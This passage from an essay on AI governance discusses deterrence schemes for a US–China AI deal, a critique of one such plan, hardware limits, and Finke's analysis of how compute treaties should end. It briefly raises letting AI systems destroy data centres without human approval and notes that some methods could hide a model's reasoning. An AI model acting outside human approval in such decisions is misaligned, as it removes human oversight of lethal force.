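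One reply is that speed may not be the main source of danger. If alignment research made progress during the deal, people would enter a later race knowing much more about how to control the systems they built, and that knowledge could outweigh the danger from a modest increase in speed. They could also choose to go slower than their hardware allowed. The reply is less convincing if the whole race lasts a day, because nobody would have time to use the knowledge or choose a slower pace.

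#### The threat to destroy data centres

Forethought describes how Plan A's promise to destroy the new hardware would work. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. If one country cheated, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

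A country would have to prove the cheating and carry out its threatened attack very fast. If the feedback loop takes days, the search for proof may also take days, and the cheating country could copy its models elsewhere before the attack. With more than two major powers, a country might also need a rival's help to carry out its threat.

Forethought's greatest concern is whether countries would be willing to attack a cheat. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from striking. Here the same fear would stop a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, since it would lose its own in return. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Each country would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so if both sides destroyed everything else, China's compute would drop from more than half of America's to a tenth. The plan also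 requires destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly.

Forethought suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centres without human approval. That might make the threat more believable, but it would contradict what Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen, that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

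The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan adds that the signs that a country was building dangerous AI would be unclear. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the evidence of dangerous AI might be a disputed judgment by a panel of experts. Each government would also have to worry that the other might use the threat for an unrelated purpose, for example because the other's economy depended less on AI chips.

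He also finds almost nothing in the plan about how governments would settle disagreements before they reached that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi gives way. The plan's author replied that even a loose deal would be better than none, and that the group would welcome a better design. A numerical cap would help a little by leaving governments fewer open questions to take to their leaders, though they would still argue over measurements, as they did over the weight of warships.

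#### Holding back hardware first

Forethought's alternative, which is close to Plan A*, is to stop building chips and chip factories and then let capability rise slowly through better methods. The main drawback is that developers may find it safer to gain capability from bigger models that reason in readable text than from new methods that hide a model's reasoning. Secret projects can also get hold of discoveries more easily than chips. Forethought says it isn't sure which course is safer.

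It favors starting with hardware limits because they are easier to change. If the limits prove too strict, governments can allow more chips. If governments start with abundant chips and then learn that they can't verify the deal, they have to destroy very valuable hardware. The naval powers scrapped dozens of warships after 1922, but warships, unlike chips, brought in no revenue. This seems the most persuasive part of the argument, since it doesn't depend on knowing how fast a future race would be.

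### How an agreement would end

Most proposals to limit AI treat the limit as temporary but include little about how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined nuclear, biological and environmental agreements, along with the Washington treaty, and found that none specifies the conditions under which it has served its purpose and ends entirely. Their terms on ending mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

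Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a treaty that sets a ceiling on training compute and lets them raise it in steps. He judges the possible conditions for raising it by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can tell that the signatories have met them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. He ranks accuracy first and precedent last.

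A fixed end date is the easiest condition to verify and has the most precedent, but the danger may not have passed by then. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also spend its last years preparing for a burst of growth. Iran's planned growth in enrichment capacity shows how a known expiry date can weaken an agreement while everyone still complies with it.

A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately. It might estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without the limit, or decide whether researchers had solved a list of specific technical problems. Governments may resist giving the council the final decision, because they might weigh unemployment or military risks differently, or be more cautious. Companies with billions at stake would try to meet the wording of any condition without meeting its purpose.

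Leaving out an exit clause would not avoid the problem. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke expects that a government that can't lawfully withdraw would be more likely to break the agreement, especially since in his scenario concern for its reputation is almost its only reason to comply.

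He therefore recommends combining several of these ideas. The first limit would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, founded at the start, would work out the conditions for safe development. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw before the period ended after giving four months' notice. This leaves the hardest question until later, but by then the organisation should know more about the risks than anyone does when the treaty is signed.

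The four-month notice period is based on how fast a data centre can be built. Finke imagines an outsider that obtains enough chips to match the signatories' largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the signatories bound while the outsider caught up. The Washington treaty could allow two years' notice because battleships took so long to build.

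A short notice period protects signatories from outsiders better than it protects them from one another. If a signatory announced that it was leaving, the others would have only four months to prepare for a race that its engineers might have planned for years. The London naval treaties dealt with outsiders separately, through escalator clauses. An AI agreement could do the same by letting parties quickly match an outsider's growth while requiring much longer notice from a party that wanted to leave.
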